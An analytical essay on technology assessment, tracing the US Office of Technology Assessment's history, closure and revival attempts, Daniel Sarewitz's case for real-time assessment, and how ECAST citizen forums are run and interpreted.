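# Daniel Sarewitz, ECAST and participatory technology assessment

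## Technology assessment and the office that Congress closed

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform decisions about that technology. For example, a study might examine how often lie detectors err before a legislature decides whether employers may use them. The practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s. The US Congress had its own agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. Several European countries set up agencies on the same model.

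Daniel Sarewitz, a geologist by training, was a consultant to the science committee of the House of Representatives from 1989 to 1993, when the OTA was still writing reports for such committees. He later helped found the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a centre at Arizona State University that he directed and then co-directed. He came to think that the OTA's kind of assessment, in which experts forecast and politicians decide, could not serve its purpose. CSPO runs discussion days for members of the public with ECAST, a network that universities, science museums and policy groups formed in 2010.

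### How the office worked

The OTA began with Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee. In the mid-1960s he started asking industrialists and academics, off the record, how Congress should deal with new technology. The term "technology assessment" originated in his circle and first appeared in a public document in 1966, according to Adam Keiper's history of the office, *Science and Congress* (The New Atlantis, 2004–05). Many of the people Daddario consulted were worried about the environment and wanted advance warning of technology's side effects.

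Mistrust of the White House finally moved Congress to act. Senator Edward Bartlett had already complained in 1963 that committees weighing a research programme had to rely on the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher, a Republican supporter of the new office, told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

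The Technology Assessment Act of that year directed the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. It did not define technology assessment, and no definition has ever been authoritative, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) notes. Academics who used the term disagreed over whether it meant forecasting or analyzing what was already happening. Keiper reports that inside the agency it came to mean "Whatever OTA is doing now."

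Under the act, a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set the office's policy. Its chair alternated between the two chambers. A study could begin only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative in consultation with the board. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one. Chairs could make requests for themselves, for the senior minority member or for a majority of their committee, though in practice the office also wanted the senior minority member's assent.

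Once the board approved a request, a small staff team reviewed the existing research, hired contractors for parts of the work, held workshops and convened an advisory panel representing rival interests. For a 1993 study of drug companies' research spending, the panel included economists, activists, company officials, liberals and conservatives. Outside reviewers then criticised the draft. With a staff of fewer than 200, the office drew on perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. A report typically took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars.

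The finished report set out policy options but recommended none of them. Some legislators found this maddening, and one leading congressman told the *New York Times* that he wanted clear strategic advice. But an office that answered to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could hardly have survived if it had recommended particular policies. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has also argued that many members want someone they trust to give them the pros and cons of each option, not to tell them what to do.

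The OTA produced about 750 publications over its life, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Its appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, its last full year, but adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992.

A few reports clearly influenced the law. After a House committee asked about the polygraph in 1983, the office reviewed the scientific literature and found no scientific validity for using it to screen personnel. In criminal investigations, the polygraph detected lies better than chance, but with error rates that could be significant. Congress strictly limited employers' use of it in 1988. In 1994 the office examined a Social Security Administration plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It judged the upgrade sound but the plans for using the computers poorly developed. Congress used options from the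 report and saved several hundred million dollars.

Most of the office's reports have no such record of use. Congressional staff said in surveys that the reports were useful, but nobody knows how many were read in Congress. The office also wrote one-page summaries for members, and one representative asked whether these could be double-spaced.

### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 Republicans won control of Congress for the first time in four decades, on a programme that included cuts to Congress's own spending. The OTA cost roughly one per cent of the congressional budget, so closing it saved little money, but it let the new majority show that it had given up an entire agency. A proposal to move the work into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million, failed. The office shut on 29 September 1995.

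Representative Ron Packard, who steered the spending bill through the House, gave duplication as the main reason for closing the OTA. He said other agencies "do the same thing", though he conceded that the OTA had done a good job. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, employed accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' daily requests. Later events favour Inouye. The auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed 16 by April 2020, whereas the OTA in its maturity had published 20 to 30 reports a year.

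The charge that the office was slow has more merit, and its supporters made it as well as its critics. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, said that reports often came well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, told Keiper that the office dealt with "termites in the basement problems" and seldom with immediate threats. That is a fair defence of the reports on dementia and terrorism, which people were still citing a decade later. It is a weaker answer to a committee that had to vote within a month, though staff did offer briefings and preliminary findings while a study was under way.

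Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, believed members should talk to scientists directly rather than through an agency. Keiper replies that scientists disagree, that many explain themselves badly, and that a legislator who calls one or two of them has no way to tell a sound adviser from a crank.

Keiper considers perceived bias the most important reason for Republicans' lasting hostility to the office, though few of them said in public that they thought it was biased. This perception went back to 1977, when Daddario, the OTA's first director, resigned amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted the post for a former aide. Both men denied the reports. Board members had been placing their own people on the staff, and the next director, Russell Peterson, ended the practice.

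The office ran into worse trouble over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984 it published a background paper by a single contractor, a physicist, without using its usual panels. He concluded that the chance of the shield working as advertised was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political aim of discrediting the plan ahead of objective analysis, although the same Heritage paper praised the office's quality controls in general. The OTA's director chose three analysts to review the background paper, and they commended it. Two fuller OTA reports, in 1985 and 1988, were also pessimistic. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later defended the experts by saying they could see that the technology would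 not work as claimed, "so they said so".

Even if the office was right about missiles, that would not settle the wider complaint of political bias. Former staff told Keiper that the agency was "80 to 90 percent Democratic", and one of them wrote that its reports generally favoured federal intervention over markets and the states. Critics had predicted this before the office opened and nicknamed it the "Office of Technology Harassment". The management writer Peter Drucker objected that nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology. Together, these objections make a forecast of harm look like a pretext for regulation, even if it comes with a list of neutral-sounding options.

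The office also had few defenders. It had worked for committee chairs, and the large class of first-term members in 1995 barely knew it existed.

Another line of criticism came from people who wanted more technology assessment. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote that the OTA had encouraged the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, when value judgments go into the choice of what to study and how. He also faulted it for never developing a way to include laypeople's informed views. One former staff member called the charge that the office lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, described participation as a bedrock principle, but he had in mind representatives of organised stakeholder groups. The two sides partly meant different things by participation. The OTA consulted interested parties very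 widely, but it had no regular means of finding out what people without an organised interest would think once they knew the facts.

### What came afterwards

At first Congress turned more often to the National Academies, the private body of eminent scientists it had chartered in 1863, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. The Academies work in nearly the opposite way to the OTA, because their committees must usually reach a consensus and make recommendations. They also often took longer than the OTA had, and when Keiper wrote, they did five times as many studies for executive agencies as for Congress.

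The GAO became the main substitute. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a pilot assessment, and the GAO chose to study biometric checks at the border. An outside review found the result only minimally useful to Congress. The work grew slowly until January 2019, when the GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. It acted on guidance in spending reports and had no statute specifically for technology assessment. The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, describes a draft bill that would supply one. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a companion draft that would create a congressional science and technology adviser, as the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended in 2019.

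Others have wanted to bring back the OTA itself. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2001 Holt found 87 cosponsors for a bill to do so. In 2004 the House rejected $30 million for a similar centre inside the GAO. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for the OTA, but the final law left the money out. Takano, Beyer and other House members (2025) asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026.

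Bills to rename and reform the office fared no better, and their support shrank. LegiScan lists 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican for the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), 32 Democrats for the 2022 bill of the same name, and 11 for the 2023 version. None got past the House Administration Committee.

The reforms in these bills closely follow the old complaints. The *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) would have let any member request a study, which would have given the office the wider following it lacked in 1995. Staff could have briefed members from existing research without waiting for the board, and could have released preliminary findings. The office would have had to take on equal numbers of requests from each party, as far as practicable, and coordinate with the GAO and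 the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication.

The latest attempt to revive the OTA, H.R. 10946, reached the House on 29 October 2026 and would rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's sponsors are the Democrats Mark Takano, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and the Republican Jay Obernolte. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups could serve on its staff for up to a year. The bill does not specify an amount of funding.

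Backers of the new office cite artificial intelligence as a prominent reason for creating it. In U.S. Representative Don Beyer's press release (2026), Foster says that AI makes forward-looking, non-partisan advice more important than ever. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* argues that neither existing agency meets the need, because the GAO mostly evaluates programmes already running and the Congressional Research Service must cover every subject before Congress. The new office would provide both quick answers and long studies. It is unclear whether one staff can do both, since the OTA's thoroughness made it slow.

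The bill arrived with about two months left on the congressional calendar, and some supporters are not waiting for it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated 19 November, asks congressional leaders to provide $20 million to restart the OTA under the existing law and to pursue the reforms in parallel. The signatories write that Congress depends on "the parties it is supposed to check" on questions such as whether AI safety evaluations are reliable.

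Their remedy is independent experts. The 2023 bill did not provide for public participation, and neither Will's account of the 2026 bill nor the Federation's statement mentions a role for lay citizens.

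## Sarewitz's case for a different kind of assessment

Sarewitz made his case in 2005, ten years after the OTA closed, in the essay "This Won't Hurt a Bit". It is one of three essays in *The Future of Technology Assessment*, by Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon (2005), a collection for the Wilson Center. He criticizes what he calls conventional technology assessment, in which experts make forecasts and political decisions follow. He wanted to replace it with a method he had worked out three years earlier with David Guston, who taught public policy at Rutgers University.

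### An experiment without consent

The essay opens with a mock letter thanking the reader for taking part in the experiment of technological change. Some of the experiment's subjects will become richer or healthier, and others will lose their jobs. It has no control group, nobody can repeat it, and nobody systematically monitors it. Nobody asked the subjects for consent, and they could leave only by living like hermits. The essay's moral claim is that a fairly small number of people choose what to research and build, and their choices change the lives of people thousands of miles away who may not know that anyone is choosing.

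This description is mostly right, but individual consent cannot be the remedy. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial without stopping it for everyone else, whereas nobody can refuse a motorway or a power grid only for themselves. At most, the premise supports a collective say, and people in a democracy already have some of that because they elect the legislators who fund research. In Sarewitz's account, this say has been limited. Advocates of science promised that research would benefit society, and also held that the benefits were too unpredictable for the public to scrutinise. He is right that nobody should use both arguments. Voters may well deserve more influence over research, but they are not quite like subjects who were never asked for consent.

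### Why forecasts fail

Technology assessment was supposed to give Congress expert forecasts of where a technology was leading, so that it could make decisions about the technology in time. Sarewitz thinks this cannot work for the technologies that matter most. Experts can make plausible forecasts about a specific and fairly mature product, such as a nuclear reactor or a drug. But society changes most when many technologies act together, as cars do with refineries, roads and suburbs. Because its parts depend on each other, such a group is very hard to change once it is in place, and nobody can accurately predict how it will affect society over decades.

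Together, these points mean that a society can still change course early on, when it does not yet know which way to go. By the time it knows, it has built too much around the technology to change course.

Sarewitz overstates how hard it is to change course later. Governments took lead out of petrol and chlorofluorocarbons out of refrigerators long after both were in wide use. But manufacturers could replace those ingredients and leave the rest of the system alone, which is much harder to do with oil.

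His view of prediction is also less absolute than it sounds, because he makes predictions himself. He writes that society in fifty years will look radically different, and that the changes will dwarf those of the previous fifty. He also says that the postwar revolutions in computing and molecular biology happened because people in government, industry and universities chose which sciences to advance, with a strong sense of what they wanted in the long term. If he is right, they looked far enough ahead to get roughly the technologies they wanted, though this doesn't show that they could predict the side effects, which were the concern of technology assessment.

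According to Sarewitz, the OTA quickly moved away from the conventional model. It mostly surveyed the state of knowledge on a controversial subject or answered focused questions, such as whether alternative cancer treatments work. He says forecasting technology to support decisions was never part of its work. Michael Rodemeyer, who had spent fifteen years on the House science committee's staff, agrees in the same collection that the office largely gave up foresight, but he stresses political reasons, citing both conservative suspicion of regulation and members of Congress who saw little practical use in such studies.

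"Never" is too strong, because the OTA's missile defence studies forecast whether a system that did not yet exist would work, though this is the narrow kind of forecast that Sarewitz considers feasible. His account also weakens one possible argument for his own view. If the OTA mostly avoided forecasting, its closure is not evidence that forecasting fails, so the case against conventional technology assessment has to rest on the reasoning about interlocking technologies.

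### Analysis at a distance from decisions

Analysts can always attach a probability to a scenario, but they cannot make politicians act on it, which Sarewitz considers a deeper problem than prediction itself. He quotes the science policy scholar Harvey Brooks, who wrote in 1976 that "political momentum and bureaucratic balance of power" tended to determine outcomes more than any rational process did. Conventional technology assessment put the experts in a separate office, away from the researchers whose choices they studied, and relied on politicians to make controversial decisions based on disputable claims about the future.

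The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, which began in the early 1990s, had the same weakness. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, note that the law gave it five per cent of the project's spending, so a small budget can hardly explain its lack of influence. It paid academics to study the ethical, legal and social questions that genetics raised. But they worked apart from the geneticists, no decision-maker was waiting for their results, and they did not ask what the project should research. Neither the academics nor the geneticists tried to change this separation, because it protected the independence of both groups.

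The OTA's record is more mixed. Its polygraph and Social Security studies affected what Congress did, and the Congressional Research Service credits its work with helping to shape laws on energy, health care and the environment. Separate analysis can evidently matter when a committee has a specific question and a decision to make. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) offers another explanation for the office's weakness: too few members used it. On that view, the remedy is to give more members a reason to ask questions.

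Sarewitz would instead move the analysis to where researchers make their choices. The assessors would be less independent, since they would work inside a research programme and be funded by it. They could come to share some of the loyalties of the scientists whose testimony Senator Bartlett distrusted.

### Real-time technology assessment

Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed that social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers from the start of a research programme. The economist John Steelman had already endorsed such collaboration in a 1947 government report, and Dutch researchers had been feeding assessments back into the design of technologies since the 1980s. Guston and Sarewitz took as their example nanotechnology, the design of materials at the scale of atoms, into which the US government was putting more than $400 million in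 fiscal 2001.

Their method has four components, which run at the same time:

- Historical case studies look for past technologies that resemble the new one. For artificial cells, assessors might study organ transplants, or ask why the public reacted differently to genetic modification in medicine and in farming.
- Research mapping uses publications and interviews to find out which laboratories are doing what, and where an assessment might make a difference.
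- Communication and early warning tracks press coverage and surveys what people know, hope and fear about the technology.
- Technology assessment and choice begins with scenarios of possible effects. Researchers and members of the public discuss these, and assessors record whether anything changes as a result.

Guston and Sarewitz accept that nobody can foresee where the research will lead, but they argue that good decisions do not require such foresight. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The Federal Reserve changes interest rates slightly and sees what happens. When the future is uncertain, they argue, it is often best to take a small step, watch the results closely and make corrections.

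The hurricane example is weaker than it looks, because engineers who write building codes know roughly how strong the winds get and how often, and nobody has such records for a new technology. Small corrections also work best when harm appears gradually and people can undo it. Guston and Sarewitz concede that their approach favours manageable outcomes but does not ensure them. Their approach would be a poor defence against the danger that the computer scientist Bill Joy described in 2000, of tiny machines that copy themselves and escape control. The method also uses forecasting as one of the tools for writing the scenarios, but people can discuss and revise a scenario without treating it as a reliable guide to the future.

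### From a first scenario to a different choice

Zeolites are crystals with tiny pores that can trap particular molecules. Early research suggested that chemists could design artificial ones to capture specific organic pollutants. Guston and Sarewitz imagine releasing such crystals into dirty air to remove pollutants. This would respond to public concern about pollution but create a new concern, because people would breathe in the crystals.

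In such an assessment, the mapping work could identify laboratories designing the crystals. Assessors would visit them, learn what the researchers have in mind and write a first scenario, S, in which free-floating crystals clean the air. Surveys would show that people worry about inhaling them. The researchers would then meet members of the public, and together they would develop two alternatives, S′ and S″. Guston and Sarewitz don't describe these, but S′ might keep the crystals inside a factory chimney, and S″ might use crystals that quickly break down.

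The researchers discuss the alternatives with colleagues. They may then ask different research questions or pursue a different application. Both they and the public participants use interviews, surveys or diaries to describe what they did. If S′ or S″ emerges instead of S, the assessors document it as an outcome.

Guston and Sarewitz hypothesize that such discussions will lead researchers towards more desirable effects. They call the hypothesis testable, but testing it would be difficult. A chemist might have put the crystals in a chimney anyway because it was cheaper, and diaries cannot rule that out. For comparison, assessors would need similar laboratories that had held no discussions, but the plan does not include any. Sarewitz makes the same complaint about technological change, that it has no control group.

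Early warning can also serve two quite different purposes. Guston and Sarewitz want to find objections that could become "showstoppers" before the technology exists. A laboratory that knew of these objections could redesign the crystals or work out how to sell them. In his essay for the 2005 collection, James Wilsdon of the British think tank Demos warns against public discussion as a "prophylactic" that scientists take early and then forget about. Sarewitz shares the worry, but nothing in the method prevents a sponsor from using it this way.

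### Large fields and absent publics

Guston and Sarewitz admitted that nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment. They proposed pilot projects whose success would encourage others to copy them, and they expected broad acceptance to take decades, as it had for pollution prevention. Research was moving faster than that. Bennett and Sarewitz found that the number of scientific papers with "nano" in the title rose from 1,677 in 1991 to 23,015 in 2003. Researchers could settle much of the field's direction before the pilots had shown that this kind of assessment was useful.

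Attendance is a problem because public concern usually arises after a product reaches the market, and people have little reason to give up a day to discuss something that does not exist yet. Guston and Sarewitz suggest choosing subjects that resemble existing controversies, marketing the events and perhaps paying participants, as some clinical trials do. Payment is sensible, but choosing familiar controversies is a worse answer because an early warning is most valuable before anyone is arguing about the problem.

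People will take part if somebody recruits them. Wilsdon describes NanoJury UK, in which twenty randomly selected residents of Halifax, in northern England, met regularly from April to August 2005. One of them, a taxi driver, said that "nano" had meant nothing to the group at first. The jury supported uses in health care and renewable energy, and asked for better labelling and safety testing of manufactured nanoparticles. This is good evidence that laypeople can handle the subject, though Wilsdon reports no resulting change in research.

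### From pilot projects to a general requirement

By 2005 Sarewitz had become more ambitious. He had dropped historical case studies as a separate component and added the study of how decisions change. Assessors would examine scientists' values as well as the public's. In the crystal example the researchers still made the choice, but he now counted everyone who funds, creates, uses or is affected by a technology as a potentially legitimate decision-maker. He also wanted real-time technology assessment to be compulsory in all federal programmes of potentially transformative research.

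Arizona State University had just won money from the National Science Foundation to try the approach at a new Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Congress had already passed a law requiring nanotechnology centres to integrate social and technical research as far as possible. The law also required public discussions, for example through citizens' panels. Bennett and Sarewitz report that a Democratic representative obtained this provision in exchange for her support, over the objections of Republican staff.

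Sarewitz argued that a general requirement was practical by pointing to the boards that review the ethics of research on human subjects. The United States has thousands of them, and a publicly funded study with human subjects cannot begin until a board approves it. Scientists accept the boards even though they make research less efficient. But a review board can refuse permission for a study, and each person can decline to take part. Real-time technology assessment gives nobody either power, so it would not supply the consent that Sarewitz, in his opening letter, said was missing.

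He estimated that the system would cost about $100 million a year after a decade of growth, which he put at about 1.5 per cent of federal civilian research and development spending. These figures do not match, because the Congressional Research Service (2005) estimated that spending at $57.5 billion for fiscal 2005. At that level, $100 million is only 0.17 per cent, and 1.5 per cent would be about $860 million. A misplaced decimal point would explain most of the gap.

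The National Science Foundation planned to spend about $2.6 million a year on its nanotechnology centre, so $100 million would pay for 38 centres of that size. Spread over all civilian research, however, it would be a smaller share than the just under 0.4 per cent that nanotechnology's social research was already getting. Bennett and Sarewitz contrast that figure with the genome project's 5 per cent. Sarewitz's requirement would cover only transformative fields, but somebody would have to decide which fields counted as transformative.

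### "Not by experts alone"

In a 2010 column for *Nature*, Sarewitz argued that discussion of a new technology should start early, while its future is still uncertain, and include as many different perspectives and interests as possible. He wrote that "no one (or everyone) is an expert" on the future of a new technology. He said a small levy on the federal research budget could pay for these discussions.

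Sarewitz uses nuclear power as a warning. Government and industry embraced it with little democratic deliberation, and in the mid-1960s they rushed to build reactors. Poor technical choices, soaring costs and a public backlash followed, and then rules too inflexible to allow progress on waste or new designs. The example is a fair illustration of how hard it is to change course late, but it is weaker evidence that public discussion would have helped, because France launched its large reactor programme in 1974 with very little public debate and came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

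Sarewitz offers stem-cell research as a contrasting case. Americans fought over the destruction of embryos before the research had cured anyone. President Bush restricted public funding without prohibiting the work, and President Obama expanded it within limits. Meanwhile, scientists opened up a wider range of approaches, which Sarewitz counts as a benefit of the debate. He does not show that the debate caused this, and he leaves out any harm the restrictions may have done. The fight, which he calls "vicious," was also ordinary party politics, very different from a discussion among briefed citizens.

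A better example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT scientists wanted to combine DNA from different organisms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how a local review board held public meetings twice a week in the autumn of 1976, while the research was under threat of a complete ban. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The city adopted an ordinance in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Its two great research universities might have made it one anyway, but early public involvement clearly did not prevent it. Residents also had an obvious reason to attend the meetings, since the laboratories were in their city and the council was about to decide.

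*Open Engagement*, an article on public participation in biology, reports that many scientists reject the idea of involving laypeople in such decisions. Lord Taverne, a British politician who founded the pressure group Sense about Science, said in 2004, "You do not decide by referendum whether the Earth goes round the Sun." Wilsdon calls this a straw man. He answers that nobody is proposing a vote on facts or laypeople on every funding committee, and that the public should discuss what research is for, who needs it and who will benefit.

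This answers the remark about the Sun, but Taverne also objected to public involvement in setting research priorities, and Wilsdon does want the public to influence the direction of research. That dispute is about how to spend public money, so the remark about the Sun doesn't help resolve it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a better case for leaving the choice to scientists when he argued that outsiders can kill or mutilate the advance of science but cannot shape it. Sarewitz's history of postwar research is a good reply, because government money did shape which sciences grew.

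Laypeople may still be bad at judging which research is promising. Sarewitz cites cases in which scientists wrongly dismissed the views of English sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident and of AIDS patients in the early search for treatments. But the farmers knew their land and the patients knew their illness, so these cases support listening to people with direct experience, which a randomly chosen citizen may not have.

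### What a restored office would change

Guston and Sarewitz objected to centring technology assessment on an institution that helps Congress with scientific and technical issues, though they did not deny that Congress needs one. Part of their criticism does not apply to the office that H.R. 10946 would create, because its two-week deadline for answers favours the specific questions that Sarewitz thinks experts can handle.

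The office's supporters also want foresight. Will reports that it would cover emerging trends "of national importance". In his press release, U.S. Representative Don Beyer promises assessments of "what is on the horizon", and the coalition whose letter the R Street Institute published asks for an office that can "see what is coming before it arrives". Sarewitz's objection to prediction applies in full to broad technological change. The office would also be separate from the laboratories, and even scientists who joined its staff while on leave would have no role in their colleagues' research choices.

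An independent office's distance from laboratories helps a legislature check what researchers and companies tell it. Assessors on a laboratory's payroll could not do this as well. Congress can fund an independent office to answer its own questions and, as it did with nanotechnology, also require social research and public discussion in the laws that fund science.

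## How an ECAST citizen forum works

In participatory technology assessment, members of the public learn about a subject, discuss it and record their judgments. It can provide the public discussion that real-time technology assessment calls for, but an agency or legislature can also use it separately. Organisers call the participants "citizens", whatever their nationality, to distinguish them from experts and stakeholders.

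### From the Danish parliament to ECAST

The best-known method is the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, developed it in the late 1980s. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) describes how it works. About 15 laypeople spend two weekends reading and deciding what to ask. They then question experts in public in the parliament building and write an advisory report. The experts may correct only factual errors in the report.

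In 2009 the Board launched World Wide Views, a format that many countries could use on the same day. About 4,000 people at 44 sites in 38 countries spent a day discussing global warming. They all received the same information and voted on the same questions. Sclove puts the cost at about $900 per participant, compared with $18,000 for a typical European consensus conference. But World Wide Views participants mostly chose among answers the organisers had written, whereas a consensus conference panel chooses its own questions and writes its own answers. ECAST adopted the cheaper format and has since tried to give participants some of the freedom that a consensus conference panel has.

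Sclove presented his report at the Wilson Center in April 2010, and ECAST began at the same event. ECAST's *History* lists the founders: CSPO, the Museum of Science in Boston, the Wilson Center's science and technology programme, the citizen science groups SciStarter and Science Cheerleader, and the Loka Institute, which Sclove had founded to make research more democratic. The founders took their five objectives from his report. The network would combine public participation with expert analysis, stay partly decentralised to work quickly and cheaply, keep trying new methods, remain nonpartisan, and publish its results.

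Sclove had also considered a new office in Congress, which would have had instant standing and could have timed its studies to fit the legislative calendar. But Congress knew almost nothing about participatory assessment, and staff who remembered what had happened to the OTA would probably have avoided experiments. A network didn't need permission or an appropriation from Congress. It could also choose its own subjects and work for federal agencies, states and cities. Sclove acknowledged that a network would have to work harder to make policymakers listen, which was its main drawback.

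In his plan, museums would provide venues and skill in explaining science, universities would develop and evaluate methods, and policy groups would supply contacts with decision-makers. CSPO, which had an office in Washington, could help with methods and contacts. It developed the forum method with other network members and still runs projects, including one on removing carbon dioxide from the air, according to CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment*.

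### Finding the questions

*Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as it stood after a decade, 40 forums and about 2,100 participants. Its four authors, including Sarewitz, were describing their own work.

A project begins with focus groups of 15 to 20 people in two or three places. At first, the organisers tell them very little about the subject and ask about their hopes and concerns. They then bring in background material and the issues that experts have written about.

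In 2017 ECAST held meetings about driverless cars in Baltimore and in Cumberland, a small city in rural Maryland. The organisers first asked about transport and automation in general, and about the hopes and concerns of participants' friends and families. Someone who cannot afford a car may care more about whether the bus comes, and is much more likely to say so when asked about getting around than when asked about driverless cars. The organisers raised the experts' remaining concerns at a second meeting. The groups shared many of the experts' concerns but ranked them differently, which persuaded ECAST to start later projects with the public.

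Next, experts and stakeholders hold a workshop to discuss how to define the policy problem, which questions need public judgment and what participants will have to know. They also respond to what the focus groups said. ECAST accepts advocates at this stage because it wants the full range of positions. A committee of experts with differing views then reviews the materials, and a small trial run shows which parts are unclear.

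The public therefore raises its concerns first, but the organisers still decide which of them reach the agenda. One safeguard is to let participants reject the technology. In 2017 Harvard scientists planning a field experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth approached ECAST about a forum on their project. ECAST was wary of helping to win public acceptance for it, so it instead organised forums on such research in general, where participants could answer "we should not". ECAST offered the same choice in a later project on driverless cars. This partly addresses Wilsdon's worry about "prophylactic" discussion, since a sponsor who wants reassurance risks public rejection.

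### The day of the forum

The forum brings together 80 to 100 people, usually in a science museum or a university. They sit at tables of six to eight, each with a neutral facilitator. In each session they watch a short video, discuss the topic, complete a group activity and fill in individual worksheets. If several cities take part, they all use the same materials except in one session on a local issue.

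ECAST recruits through email lists, the media, partner organisations and face-to-face canvassing. It uses census figures to guide the mix of ages, ethnicities and education levels, and adds criteria that suit the subject, such as how people usually travelled for driverless cars. Participants typically receive $100. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that payment may affect people's answers, but found they could not recruit a diverse enough group without it.

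The organisers try to limit the number of participants who work on the subject or campaign about it. Such people can already lobby and testify, and they tend to dominate discussions because they know more and feel more strongly. This is sensible for lobbyists, but applied strictly, the rule could exclude taxi drivers from a forum on driverless cars, even though they have a great deal to lose and may have nobody lobbying for them.

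Participants get an information packet two weeks before the forum. At the forum they also use "stakeholder cards", which briefly describe the views of experts and interested groups, along with common public concerns. At some forums experts answer questions, but only through an intermediary, so they cannot take over a discussion.

ECAST surveys participants before and after the forum. On the worksheets, they rate statements on a five- or seven-point scale, rank options and give written reasons, which show decision-makers why people preferred an option. In the original World Wide Views format, participants mainly voted on multiple-choice questions. Observers take notes at the tables, and ECAST also transcribes recordings of the discussions if it has enough money.

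All this produces more material than the staff can analyse in time, so they present preliminary results to experts and stakeholders at a second workshop and ask them what to examine further. This makes it more likely that somebody will use the results, but also gives interested parties some say over which findings get attention.

### What the votes can show

ECAST does not project a forum's results onto the wider population, because the participants are volunteers whom it has selected for diversity. If 60 of 100 randomly sampled people favoured an option, the share of the population in favour would probably lie within about ten percentage points of 60 per cent. Nobody can calculate such a margin of error for an ECAST forum, even if ECAST recruits more people in the same way.

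Forum participants can be very unrepresentative of the population. ECAST's *Technology Assessment and Public Participation* (2012) compares the participants at four American forums on biodiversity with the census. Of the participants, 29.2 per cent had graduate degrees, compared with 10.4 per cent of the population, and 4.3 per cent lacked a high school diploma, compared with 14.4 per cent. Few were on the political right, which affected the results because right-leaning participants agreed less strongly that biodiversity was as important as the economy. ECAST then decided to pay participants and screen them more carefully. Statistical weighting could not have done much to correct the 2012 figures, because only about a dozen of the 277 participants lacked a diploma.

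Comparisons between cities also need care. ECAST uses standard statistical tests for them, but the usual versions assume that people answer independently. People who have spent a day talking at the same table influence one another, so a difference between Boston and Phoenix can look more certain than it is.

A forum can still show that some briefed people hold a view, and why. If a participant points out a risk that the engineers missed, it doesn't matter how she was recruited. The surveys can show whether participants say they changed their minds, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the briefing or the conversation caused the change. If nearly all participants in several cities choose the same option, that is some evidence of wider support. The evidence is weaker if traits the volunteers share, such as a willingness to spend a day discussing technology, could explain the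 choice. A 55–45 split among participants doesn't show which side has a national majority.

A forum explores what some people think after they have learned about a subject and heard each other's reasons. An official who wants to know whether a policy is popular today should instead commission a good opinion poll, which estimates what the whole population thinks, though most people may know little about the subject.

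A randomly selected citizens' assembly comes closer to combining the two. Its organisers typically invite people by lottery, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population. It usually meets for several days or weekends and writes recommendations. People who are on no museum's mailing list are as likely to be invited as anyone else. Most invitees still decline. When the Danish Board of Technology invited 2,000 random people to a consensus conference, it typically heard back from 100 to 200. An assembly therefore has a better claim to reflect the public than an ECAST forum, but it too consists of people who chose to come. ECAST could send random invitations without changing the rest of the day, and this would be a clear improvement if a sponsor would pay for it.

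### Whether the briefing steers the answers

Participants need facts, and someone has to choose which ones go into the briefing. Kaplan and colleagues admit that any briefing frames the issue to some degree. To check for this, they compare the forum's results with what the unbriefed focus groups said, and they use the observers' notes to see how participants draw on the briefing.

Comparing the forum with the focus groups can show that a concern has disappeared. But the focus groups are small and have different members, so the briefing may not have caused the difference. Agreement between the two is not independent confirmation either, because the organisers use the focus groups' concerns to write the briefing. It is cleaner to compare what the focus group members say before and after they see the experts' material, because they are the same people.

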